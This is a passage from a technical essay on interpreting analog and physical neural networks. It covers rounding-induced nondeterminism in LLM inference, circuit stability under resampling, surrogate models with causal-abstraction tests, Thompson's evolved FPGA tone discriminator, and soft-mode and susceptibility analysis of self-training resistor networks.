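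The differences come from rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the order of addition depends partly on the batch's size. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier.

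*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect answers. Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

The resemblance to analog noise is limited, however, because engineers can remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version of one operation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers added the method to SGLang, a widely used program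 for running language models.

Even without this fix, a researcher who runs the same batch on the same machine with the same software normally gets identical results. An analog chip has no comparable setting that makes thermal noise repeat. The errors also differ in size. Rounding changed the model's choice at token 103 in fewer than 1% of runs, while the analog multiplications that Rasch and colleagues simulated were typically off by about 15%, partly because of fresh noise. When patching digital models, researchers can keep rounding from contributing to the difference between patched and unpatched runs by processing both inputs in batches of the same size.

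### Circuits as statistical estimates

Even when runs repeat exactly, the conclusions of interpretability research can be inexact. Researchers usually want to know which components matter for a task in general, so they average patching or attribution scores over many inputs and keep the highest-scoring connections, which they call a circuit. Méloux and colleagues treat the circuit as a statistical estimate, because another sample of inputs could produce a different one.

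In their results for GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. With a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. They also drew 100 new datasets at random from the original data and found a circuit for each. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561, about what two circuits of 100 connections would have if they shared 72. In some cases, analysis settings mattered even more. In a version of Llama 3.2, one combination of settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit.

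Wu and colleagues reduced some of this variation with a better scoring rule. The standard method averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, then multiplies that average by the total change in the component's activation. Their version multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

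Better scoring can't help if the model really uses different circuits for different wordings. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence patterns for the verb task whose circuits shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues report a high average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, but they didn't paraphrase the verb task. An average over mixed wordings can also look stable while describing none of them well.

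Analog noise is less of a special problem when a researcher wants an average over inputs, because that already requires many runs. Each comparison can use a new pair of inputs instead of repeating one pair. Suppose the average effect is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between inputs, and the hardware noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per run. The variance of one comparison is then 0.05² + 2 × 0.5² = 0.5025, compared with 0.5 for repeated runs of one pair. The 392 comparisons needed to detect an effect in one pair can therefore cover 392 different pairs with almost no loss of precision. If the hardware noise were only 0.02, inputs would contribute more of the variance than the hardware, and the noise would increase the number of comparisons needed by about a third.

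Noise complicates the usual test of a finished circuit. The researcher patches everything outside the circuit, measures how much the output still changes between two inputs, and divides this by the change in the full model. A perfect circuit scores 1. Wu and colleagues found that extremely bad scores on individual inputs often come from how the score is defined rather than from a bad circuit. Dividing by a small number magnifies small errors, and on an analog device noise could push the measured change in the full model close to zero. Averaging both changes over many runs before dividing avoids most of this problem.

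Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap between circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. On an analog chip, a low overlap could come from the inputs or the hardware. To separate them, the analyst can run the same inputs through the chip twice and find a circuit each time. A deterministic digital model would give an overlap of 1 between the two circuits, so any shortfall on the chip comes from the hardware.

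## Explaining a digital model of the device

Patching and attribution take a lot of work on an analog device, partly because every experiment has to run on the hardware. An analyst can instead fit a digital model, called a surrogate model, to the device's behavior and study that. A surrogate gives the same output every time for the same input, and the analyst can compute its gradients and read or overwrite any of its signals, so every interpretability method can be applied to it.

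The analyst first records the device's outputs for many inputs, along with any internal signals that can be measured, and fits the surrogate to these recordings. The analyst then interprets the surrogate and arrives at a claim, for example that one signal carries the tense of the sentence and that the output depends on it. This claim is only about the surrogate, so the analyst finally tests whether it also holds for the device.

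The amount of fitting needed depends on what the analyst already knows about the device. An analyst who has the weights read out from a crossbar already has most of a surrogate, and fitting only adds details such as the converters' nonlinearity. For other devices, the analyst may have a wiring diagram, or only inputs and outputs.

### Fitting the average and the noise

Because an analog device gives slightly different outputs for the same input, the surrogate should predict a range of outputs instead of a single value:

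y = f(x; θ) + σ(x)·n

Here f is the average response to input x, θ is the surrogate's adjustable parameters, σ(x) is the size of the fluctuations, and n is a new random number on each run. Fitting adjusts f and σ to make the recorded outputs as probable as possible. Without the noise term, a flexible model would memorize each fluctuation. Noise that passes through nonlinear units also shifts the average output, so the surrogate needs noise terms where the noise arises.

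Measuring the device's noise shows how much the surrogate could still improve. Suppose repeated runs of one input vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the surrogate's predictions typically miss a single run by 0.51. The squared errors add up, so the surrogate's own error is √(0.51² − 0.5²), or about 0.1, and the rest is noise that no model could predict.

A surrogate's good fit is guaranteed only under conditions like those in the recordings. In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, a simulation failed to train the optical network even though it included an accurate noise model. Interpretability experiments can also take a surrogate outside its fitted range, because a patch may create a combination of internal signals that never occurred in the recordings.

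### Predicting circuits chosen for being unreadable

The physical unclonable function, a circuit studied in security research, is a favorable example. It serves as a chip's fingerprint because its responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce. In one common design, two electrical signals race through a chain of stages. One input bit per stage determines whether the signals go straight or swap tracks, and the output depends on which signal arrives first. A chain of 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, far too many to record.

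Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, showed that a small sample of input-output pairs is enough to predict how such circuits respond. They simulated the circuits and fitted a model that adds up the delays along each track. The model predicted 95% of new responses correctly with 640 pairs and 99.9% with 18,050 pairs, and the larger fit took 0.6 seconds. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues followed up on real chips in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* and needed 6,500 pairs to exceed 99% accuracy. Reducing the error well below 1% took disproportionately more data, partly because delays on a real chip don't add up perfectly. The model's accuracy was still higher than the chips' own consistency, since only 95% to 97% of their responses stayed the same when the supply voltage varied by 5%.

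The attackers predicted these circuits' outputs without measuring any delays, and their model didn't recover the delays either. The model of a 64-stage circuit has 128 delays, two per stage, but its output depends on only 65 combinations of them. Multiplying all the delays by the same factor doesn't change the output, which depends only on which signal arrives first. The attackers also knew the circuit's design. For a chip that combined the outputs of six such chains into one bit, they needed 200,000 pairs and 31 hours of computing to reach 99% accuracy.

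### Why matching outputs is not enough

Suppose a device adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first adding b and c, then adding a. Its digital surrogate first adds a and b, then adds c. The two always give the same output, so an analyst can't distinguish them with any amount of input-output data. An analyst who studies the surrogate will wrongly conclude that the device adds a and b first.

Activation patching exposes the mistake. Let the first input be (1, 2, 3) and the second (4, 5, 7). In the surrogate, the intermediate sum a + b is 9 for the second input, and patching it into the run on the first input gives 9 + 3 = 12. On the device, the signal supposed to correspond to this sum is b + c, which is 12 for the second input. Patching it in gives 1 + 12 = 13, so the surrogate's prediction of 12 was wrong.

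Causal abstraction, which Barez and colleagues include in their survey's mathematical foundations, turns this into a general test. It asks when a simple causal model is a faithful description of a more complicated system. The analyst needs a translation τ from the device's signals to the surrogate's, and a matching translation ω from interventions on the device to interventions on the surrogate. The surrogate passes if

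τ(D(x, i)) = S(x, ω(i))

for every input x and intervention i under study. D(x, i) is the state of the device when it processes x under the intervention, and S is the same for the surrogate. In words, the same intervention must have the same effect in both.

On a noisy device, both sides of the comparison are distributions, so the analyst must compare averages and spreads, and decide beforehand how much disagreement is tolerable. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of agreement, because a few noisy runs will rarely reveal one. If the run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating a patch's effect to within ±0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 770 patched and 770 unpatched runs. The surrogate passes for that patch if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance around its prediction.

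The translation should be simple and fixed in advance, because one that could be any function might do the computation itself, and then almost any surrogate would pass. It's also important to test interventions that weren't used in the fitting. An analyst who can't reach a device's internal signals can test only changes to the inputs and to conditions such as temperature and supply voltage.

Neuroscientists have run a version of this test on living brains. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes how researchers fitted network models to neural recordings, then checked the models' predictions against experiments that used light to alter the activity of chosen neurons. Some realistic constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved these predictions in both simulated and mouse data. Building a device's known structure into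 an analog surrogate could similarly make the surrogate more reliable under intervention. In simulations, the fitted model's gradients also predicted the effects of very small disturbances in the recorded circuit, which attribution would require of a surrogate.

### What a few internal recordings can settle

An analyst often knows how a device's parts are connected but not the exact properties of each part. Neuroscientists who have a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, are in the same position, because the map leaves out many of the physiological properties that determine how each neuron responds.

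*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of how far such a map narrows down a network's activity. In a talk with almost the same title, Beiran describes a "teacher" network that stands in for the brain and a "student" network that learns to reproduce its behavior. The two have identical connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The connections alone often left the activity ambiguous, so a student could perform the teacher's task with different internal dynamics. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons removed the ambiguity. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

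A two-neuron chain shows why it matters which neuron is recorded. The first neuron multiplies its input by an unknown gain, and the second multiplies the result by another. If an input of 1 produces an output of 6, the gains could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. Recording the second neuron adds no information, because its activity is the output. Recording the first neuron once gives the first gain, and dividing the output by that gain gives the second.

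Analog chips are a natural place to apply this theory, since their designers know the wiring and the only unknown is the mismatch of individual components. If the theory carries over, a few well-placed taps could be more useful than many arbitrary ones. But the teacher and student were the same kind of network, whereas there may be no choice of parameters that makes the surrogate's equations match a real device.

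Some evidence comes from a real nervous system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model from the fruit fly's wiring and set the unknown parameters by training the model to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. They also found that the approach is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected. This is less encouraging for crossbars, where every row connects to every column, unless most weights are close to zero.

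*Connectomes*, a review of how neuroscientists use wiring maps, cautions that a simulation built from such a map models the wiring in a single state under assumed dynamics, not the living brain. Similarly, a digital surrogate of an analog chip describes the chip only at the temperature and time of the recordings.

### Different parameters with the same activity

A small group of neurons in crabs and other crustaceans produces a steady rhythm. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated many versions of this circuit and showed that very different parameters can produce similar activity. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* notes that conductances in many animals' neural circuits can vary several-fold while the activity remains nearly identical. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier,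 Alonso and Marder, 2025) uses a model of only three neurons, which still has 27 conductances within the neurons and seven between them. Many combinations of these conductances gave similar rhythms, and the rhythm tolerated changes in the connections better than changes within the neurons.

Unrecorded parts make the problem worse. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) describes a four-neuron circuit in which two hidden neurons change how one recorded neuron appears to influence another. A neuron's recovery period after firing could produce much the same effect, so someone with only the recordings could hardly distinguish the two explanations.

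Artificial networks have this redundancy too. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments in which student networks of different widths learned to imitate a fixed teacher. Once a student was as wide as its teacher, the number of independent directions in parameter space needed to recover its behavior grew much more slowly with width. Yet three standard pruning methods kept more and more parameters as the networks widened. Much of the redundancy was therefore in combinations of parameters, where a search through individual weights would miss it.

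Accurate outputs from a surrogate are therefore no evidence that its parameters are accurate. Averaging the parameters of several good surrogates doesn't solve this and can make the outputs wrong too. In the two-neuron chain, gains of 1 and 6 fit the data, as do gains of 6 and 1, but their average, 3.5 and 3.5, gives an output of 12.25 instead of 6.

The mechanism may still be knowable. A particular device has one set of parameters at a given moment, and interventions can rule out surrogates that observing its ordinary operation cannot. Crustacean circuits with the same normal rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures, and *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* also describes milder disturbances that reveal differences in the circuits' conductances. Heating a chip or patching its signals could distinguish between competing surrogates in the same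 way.

Some differences between surrogates are also irrelevant to the explanation. For example, an explanation that concerns only the current through two resistors in series is true no matter how the total resistance is split between them.

*ApproxBrain* (2026) looks for small sets of neurons that are sufficient for a behavior. It deals with the ambiguity by requiring each set to work across a range of parameter fits. Several sets are likely to qualify, so the paper reports how much they overlap and which neurons appear in most of them. An analyst could likewise fit twenty surrogates to one chip from different starting points and trust only the claims that hold in all of them. If the surrogates predict different effects for a patch, trying that patch on the chip would rule out some of them.

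The crustacean results cast more doubt on explanations meant to cover many devices. Two chips trained separately on the same task may really work differently, in which case each needs its own explanation.

### A circuit that used more than its logic

Fitting parameters can't fix a surrogate that omits a physical effect the device depends on. The best-documented case comes from the 1990s, when Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections are set by software.

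In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) set a circuit the task of distinguishing a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a corner of 10 by 10 cells. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock or outside components for measuring time. Each cell reacts within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond.

The algorithm started from 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. Configurations with better scores were more likely to become parents of the next generation, and their offspring were randomly changed. After about 4,100 generations, the output was a clean 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. All 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

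The cells are meant to act as logic gates, but physically they are groups of transistors that amplify continuous voltages. Digital designers follow rules that keep the voltages at 0 or 1 whenever their values matter. The algorithm followed no such rules, and the score included no penalty for using any physical property that helped.

To find the working parts, Thompson first traced every connection that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells. Some had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. Fixing one cell whose own output was not connected to anything severely degraded the circuit, although two active connections also ran through that cell. Thompson suggested that such cells affected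 their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

Noise complicated the search. Holding any one of several cells in a corner fixed had an effect too small for the automatic test to detect, but the damage was obvious once the program was holding all of them fixed. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch occasional errors. An analyst who patches an analog network one component at a time could likewise miss important groups of components whose individual effects are too small to detect.

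The circuit also depended on its position on the chip and its temperature. When Thompson loaded the best configuration onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit worked across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, but made errors when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or an evening breeze cooled it to 23.5°C.

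An input-output surrogate for this circuit would be trivial to build. At its normal temperature, the circuit gave a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz, and it alternated between the two at intermediate frequencies. A short formula could reproduce this behavior almost perfectly without representing the chip's cells or delays or explaining how it measures time.

### How much of the circuit was eventually explained

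Thompson and Layzell (1999), in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, returned to the circuit with a wider set of tools. They first drew a logic diagram as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. In this diagram, whenever the input is high, the feedback loops leading to the output stage settle within 20 nanoseconds, and the output stage, itself a loop, holds its last value.

Thompson and Layzell found that the output changes only when the input falls, and reaches the right value within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit must therefore respond to how long the input was high just before it fell, which is 50 microseconds for the fast tone and 500 for the slow one. Yet the circuit seems inactive for nearly all of that time, which made its success more puzzling.

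They tried hard to find hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed many internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behavior, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit still worked, and none of these signals showed activity. A detector they built on the chip to catch extremely short pulses found none.

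They also built two surrogates. One was a computer simulation in which they varied the delays and stray capacitances extensively. The other was a physical copy made from separate small chips, which allowed easy access to the internal signals. Neither could tell the tones apart, which was the original circuit's useful function. The simulation did match much of the circuit's other behavior, including how quickly the loops settle.

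Thompson and Layzell found the best clue in the evolutionary record, in the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The diagram therefore omitted whatever enabled the ancestor to distinguish the pulses.

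Thompson and Layzell found similar oscillations inside the final circuit. When the input falls, the early loops start to oscillate from a state that depends on the pulse's length. The rest of the circuit converts the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output, and they reproduced that conversion in simulation. The conversion relies on precise delays in the connections between the loops. The cells with no path to the output all lie beside or on those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

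They never identified the physical quantity that stores the pulse's length. They guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1.

Even so, their partial explanation was enough to answer an important practical question, which is whether the circuit will keep working over time. Some circuits behave well for a long time and then suddenly change, and an evolutionary algorithm that tests each candidate for a few seconds would not detect this. In this circuit, every high half-cycle of the input returns the logic to the same resting state, so long-term misbehavior is very unlikely.

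In terms of causal abstraction, the simulation failed as a model of the whole circuit but worked for the later stages once it was given the right starting state. When a surrogate of an analog network fails, an analyst can look for missing variables in a similar way. If the surrogate's errors are larger than the run-to-run noise, they may depend on the previous input, the temperature or activity in a neighboring component, all of which the analyst can vary. Crossbar chips that digitize every layer's output narrow the search, because the intended signals between layers are recorded as numbers. In networks without such boundaries, an effect like Thompson's could be hidden almost anywhere.

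Training can also make these effects less likely. Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on one chip's quirks would score badly. These tests wouldn't rule out an effect that all the chips share, such as a stray capacitance in their common design.

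## Measuring the traces that training leaves in a physical network

A surrogate can give the same outputs as a device and still work differently inside, so an analyst also wants evidence from the device itself. In some trained networks, the analyst can apply small test currents, measure the resulting voltages, and often find the components that the network's task depends on, even without knowing what the task is.

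Physicists have worked out how to measure the traces that training leaves in networks of adjustable resistors, mostly in simulation. These networks do much less than a crossbar chip, but their physics is simple enough for exact results.

### Circuits that train themselves

A contrastive local learning network is a circuit of resistors that adjust themselves during training, without a processor. The resistors are called edges, and the junctions where they meet are called nodes. A user sets the voltages of a few input nodes, waits for the remaining voltages to settle, and reads the answer at an output node.

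Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, describe a laboratory version. Each edge is a transistor, and a voltage G stored on a capacitor sets its conductance. They built the network twice. One copy processes the input normally (the free state), while a circuit holds the other copy's output slightly closer to the correct answer (the clamped state). The electronics at each edge then change the stored voltage by

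ΔG = A₀ · t · (V_free² − V_clamped²)

where the two V's are the voltages across that edge in the two copies, A₀ is about 2,500 per volt-second and t is the length of the training step, 100 microseconds. Suppose an edge has 0.20 volts across it in the free state and 0.19 in the clamped state. The better answer goes with a smaller voltage across this edge. The rule raises G by about 1 millivolt, so the edge conducts slightly better and the voltage across it tends to fall. This rule, coupled learning, is closely related to equilibrium propagation, and it uses only measurements made at the edge itself.

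Stern and Murugan (2022), in *Learning without neurons in physical systems*, see an advantage in such training because it requires no detailed model of the system. The system's real response, including its imperfections, drives the learning. The analyst may therefore have to start from measurements, as with Hinton's mortal computers.

### Two optimizations at once

In such a network, the voltages settle almost instantly into the pattern that dissipates the least power for the given inputs. When the inputs are currents, the network minimizes a closely related quantity instead. The conductances change slowly, over many training steps, in a way that reduces the error on the task. *Physical networks become what they learn* (Stern, Guzman and colleagues, 2025) calls this double optimization and shows that training the conductances leaves traces in how the voltages settle.

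A matrix called a Hessian records the curvature around each process's minimum. The power Hessian has a row and column for every node and shows how steeply the power rises when the voltages move away from equilibrium. The cost Hessian has a row and column for every edge and shows how steeply the task error rises when the conductances change.

Each Hessian has modes, which are patterns of change, and each mode's eigenvalue gives the curvature in that direction. A mode of the power Hessian is a pattern of voltages. If its eigenvalue is low, the mode is soft, and a small current produces a large voltage change in that pattern. A mode of the cost Hessian is a pattern of conductance changes. If its eigenvalue is high, the mode is stiff, and a small change in that pattern greatly worsens the network's performance.

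The link between the two comes from asking how much the output changes when one conductance changes. For edge i, the answer is

gᵢ = −aᵢ · bᵢ

Here aᵢ is the voltage across the edge when the input current flows, and bᵢ is the voltage across it when a unit test current flows through the output nodes instead. An edge matters only if both currents produce a voltage across it.

The task error is C = ½c², where c is the difference between the actual and desired output. Differentiating twice gives the entries of the cost Hessian:

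∂²C/∂κᵢ∂κⱼ = gᵢgⱼ + c · ∂²c/∂κᵢ∂κⱼ

where κᵢ is the conductance of edge i. After successful training c is close to zero and the last term disappears. What remains depends only on the g's, so for a task with one constraint there is a single stiff mode, and its largest entries belong to the edges with the largest gᵢ.

The voltages aᵢ and bᵢ are both responses to currents, and soft modes dominate such responses, because each mode contributes in inverse proportion to its eigenvalue. If one mode is much softer than the rest, both voltages are roughly proportional to the voltage across the edge in that mode. Then

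gᵢ ≈ −k · (uᵢ/λ)²

where uᵢ is the voltage across edge i in the soft mode, λ is the mode's eigenvalue, and k depends on how strongly the input and output currents excite the mode. Since k is the same for every edge, the analyst can rank the edges without knowing it. The edges with the largest voltage in the soft mode are the ones whose change would most damage performance.

### A chain of four nodes

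Take four nodes in a row, joined by edges of 10, 0.1 and 10 microsiemens. Apart from a constant factor, the power Hessian is the network's Laplacian, a matrix whose diagonal entries are the total conductance attached to each node and whose other entries are minus the conductance between two nodes:

```
 10    −10      0      0
−10     10.1   −0.1    0
  0     −0.1   10.1  −10
  0      0    −10     10
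```

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.0995, 20 and 20.1. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to a uniform shift of all four voltages, which drives no current. The lowest nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to the pattern 0.502, 0.497, −0.497, −0.502. The first two voltages shift together and the last two shift together in the opposite direction, so 99% of the voltage drop lies across the middle edge.

Suppose the chain's task is to produce 10.2 volts between its ends when a current of 1 microampere flows through it. These conductances produce exactly that voltage. The table shows how much the voltage falls when one conductance rises.

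| Edge | Conductance | Voltage drop in the soft mode | Fall in output if the conductance rises by 0.01 microsiemens | Fall in output if it rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0001 volts | 0.009 volts |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.91 volts | 0.91 volts |
| Last | 10 | 0.005 | 0.0001 volts | 0.009 volts |

The soft mode correctly picks out the middle edge and estimates its gᵢ well, but its estimates for the other two edges are only about a quarter of the exact values. The exact values of gᵢ are −0.01, −100 and −0.01 volts per microsiemens, while the soft mode alone gives about −0.0026, −101 and −0.0026.

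The theory implicitly measures importance per unit of conductance, and the last two columns show the effect of that choice. By that measure, the middle edge matters about 9,000 times as much as the others. But drift usually changes a conductance by a percentage, and for equal percentage changes the middle edge matters only about 100 times as much. To find which edges are most dangerous when they drift, an analyst should multiply each gᵢ by the edge's conductance, which could change the ranking in a larger network.

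The chain also shows that a soft mode alone is weak evidence of learning, since nobody trained the chain and it still has one. If its task were to produce 0.1 volts between the first two nodes from a current that enters at one and leaves at the other, no current would pass through the middle edge. Changing that edge would not affect the voltage, but the soft mode would still point to it. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry or structure can create soft modes unrelated to learning.

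*The Physical Effects of Learning* (Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian, 2024) finds that training usually makes a network's soft modes relevant to its task. The paper derives this for networks that initially respond only weakly to their inputs, and checks it in simulations of small networks. During training, the softest modes became softer and more aligned with the task, while the stiffest became less aligned with it. The networks also responded more strongly to random disturbances, and their responses came to depend on fewer modes. The paper suggests that an observer could use these signs to tell whether a network has been trained. This would be easiest with a comparison measurement from before training, or from an untrained network of the same design, since a weak link left over from manufacturing would appear in both measurements.

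In one simulation, Stern and colleagues trained a network to make the voltage between two output nodes match the voltage between two input nodes elsewhere in the network. Training divided the network into two regions of nearly uniform voltage, separated by a "crack" of edges with low conductance. This was the same pattern as in the four-node chain, on a larger scale. The softest mode showed the two regions, and the stiff mode of the cost Hessian lay along the crack.

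### Finding the important edges in larger networks

Most tasks impose several constraints, and several soft modes then matter at once. Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic Imprints of Learned Solutions in Tunable Networks*, deal with this by combining all the modes into one number for each edge, based on what they call its tuning susceptibility. The analyst injects the same small current at each node in turn, lets it leave through a grounded node, and measures the voltage across the edge every time. The number is the sum of the squares:

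Sᵢ = Σₐ (voltage across edge i when the current enters at node a)²

For the four-node chain, with the last node grounded and a current of 1 microampere, the three values are 0.01, 200 and 0.03 square volts. The procedure uses no information about the task or about which nodes are inputs and outputs.

They tested the measure on simulated networks of 300 nodes. One task had two inputs and two outputs:

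V_T1 = 0.15·V_S1 + 0.3·V_S2
V_T2 = 0.2·V_S1 + 0.1·V_S2

After training, the cost Hessian had four stiff modes, one for each coefficient, with eigenvalues more than a hundred times those of the rest. The other tasks were a similar one with five outputs, sorting points into three classes (with 99% accuracy on the training data), and producing a set voltage across several distant edges. In every task, the most susceptible edges tended to have large entries in the stiff modes. The evidence is presented as maps and scatter plots, without a hit rate, so it is hard to say how many important edges an analyst would miss. The measure also worked on two simulated spring networks, where forces replace currents and displacements replace voltages.

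An edge's conductance was a poor guide to its importance. Highly susceptible edges did consistently conduct less than their neighbors because, as plots of the currents showed, some formed walls that kept a voltage difference between two regions, and others formed corridors that steered current toward a particular node. In the two-output task, a wall separated output T2 from input S2 but not from S1. This fits the task, which required T2 to depend on S2 only half as strongly as on S1, even though T2 was about equally far from both inputs.

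This explains a mechanism, although only in a modest way. Guzman and colleagues needed the task as well as the susceptibilities to reach it, because only someone who knows which nodes are inputs and which are outputs can interpret a wall. Their formula for the stiff modes also requires the task, since each entry combines the edge's full set of responses with a matrix built from the training data. Without that matrix, the analyst gets one map of important edges and cannot tell which edge serves which output.

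They also trained four networks on this task from different starting conductances. All four performed the task, but their final conductances were visibly different. As with the crustacean circuits, an explanation of one network's walls would not apply to another network.

### Whether digital networks lack such traces

Guzman and colleagues write that insight of this kind "is not possible in artificial neural networks", because those have no physical landscape. This is right in a narrow sense. An ordinary digital network computes its activations in a fixed sequence rather than by settling into a state that minimizes some quantity, so it has no power Hessian to measure.

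The claim is too strong if it means that digital networks offer no comparable insight. Digital networks also have cost Hessians, and the paper notes that the stiff modes of a classifier correspond to its decision boundary. Computing these modes requires training data, but a network's developers normally have that. Without data, only crude rankings are possible, such as sorting weights by size. Some artificial networks also minimize an energy. The paper lists Hopfield networks, an early model of memory, among the systems in which learning leaves such signatures, and a Hopfield network can run on a digital computer. The paper's own resistor networks also ran on one, since they were all simulations.

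The approach therefore applies to networks that settle into a state where some quantity is at a minimum, but most analog hardware computes in sequence. In a crossbar chip, for example, signals pass between layers in only one direction, and no single quantity is minimized across the chip.

Even in a suitable network, susceptibility contains no information that the conductances lack. An analyst who can measure every node voltage can also work out every conductance and calculate the susceptibilities in a simulation. Susceptibility is useful because it helps an analyst who hasn't been told the network's task decide where to look. Soft modes may still help when only some of the nodes have taps and the conductances are difficult to recover. A region of uniform voltage covers many nodes, so a few taps could show that the network divides in two, though not exactly where.

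### Limits of the theory and of the measurement

Guzman and colleagues name three conditions for their result: training must have succeeded, the response must minimize some quantity, and the network must stay near a known equilibrium. They found that the method still worked when a small error remained, so the first condition can be relaxed. Stern and colleagues trained 300 simulated networks and found that the simple form of the cost Hessian became accurate once the error fell below a level set by the softest mode. An analyst could therefore draw wrong conclusions from a badly trained network. The third condition is more restrictive, because a nonlinear network may have several equilibria, each with its own pattern of susceptibility.

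The transistors in the laboratory network meet the second condition only approximately. Their conductance depends on the average voltage of their two ends as well as on G, so they respond slightly differently to small signals in the two directions. If G is 2 volts above the transistor's threshold and the ends are at 0.1 and 0.4 volts, the two responses differ by almost a fifth. The difference disappears when both ends are at the same voltage, so the analyst should apply the test currents with the inputs switched off.

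Measurement noise causes the smallest relative error on the edges where accuracy matters most. In the four-node chain, a current of 1 microampere from end to end produces node voltages of 10.2, 10.1, 0.1 and 0. If each reading has an error of 0.05 volts, the voltage drop is 10 ± 0.07 volts across the important middle edge, which makes that edge easy to identify, but a barely measurable 0.1 ± 0.07 volts across each end edge.

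Squaring the voltages also prevents random errors from canceling. If the noise in each voltage drop is 1 millivolt and the network has 300 nodes, the noise adds about 300 square millivolts to every edge's total. An edge that truly drops 10 millivolts in each test scores 30,000, well above the noise, but one that drops 0.1 millivolts has a true score of only 3 and can't be detected. Multiplying two independent readings instead of squaring one removes the constant excess, because their errors are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. The remaining uncertainty is about 17 square millivolts. Stronger test currents would improve all these figures as long as the network's response stayed proportional to the current.

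Uniform drift doesn't change the ranking of susceptibility scores. If every conductance falls by 10%, every score rises by 23%. Estimates of absolute sensitivity are more vulnerable to error because, in the single-mode case, the curvature of the cost varies as 1/λ⁴, where λ is the soft eigenvalue. Underestimating λ by 10% means overestimating the curvature by 52%.

The imprint would be fairly easy to test in the laboratory with a self-adjusting network. The experimenter would measure the susceptibilities, then change each stored voltage slightly and record how much the output error grows. How well the two sets of measurements agree would show whether the imprint survives in real transistors. The published evidence for the imprint comes from simulation, and the laboratory experiments described below instead examine how much of its past a network retains.

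### Traces of earlier tasks

A network that has learned two tasks in succession might carry traces of both. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) notes that most research on physical learning has focused on how to train such systems, rather than on what they retain of an old task after learning a new one.

Chatterjee, Guzman and Liu (2025), in *Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks*, simulated a network of 256 nodes and 704 edges that learned to reproduce a voltage at one place (task A) and then at another (task B). Under the ordinary learning rule, learning B changed every edge and brought the error on A back to about its untrained level. They then added a threshold, so an edge changed only if its training signal was strong enough. Training signals fade with distance from the input and output nodes, so each task altered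 only the edges near its own nodes. At the best threshold, the combined error on the two tasks was up to a hundred times lower, and training altered only 15% to 20% of the edges.
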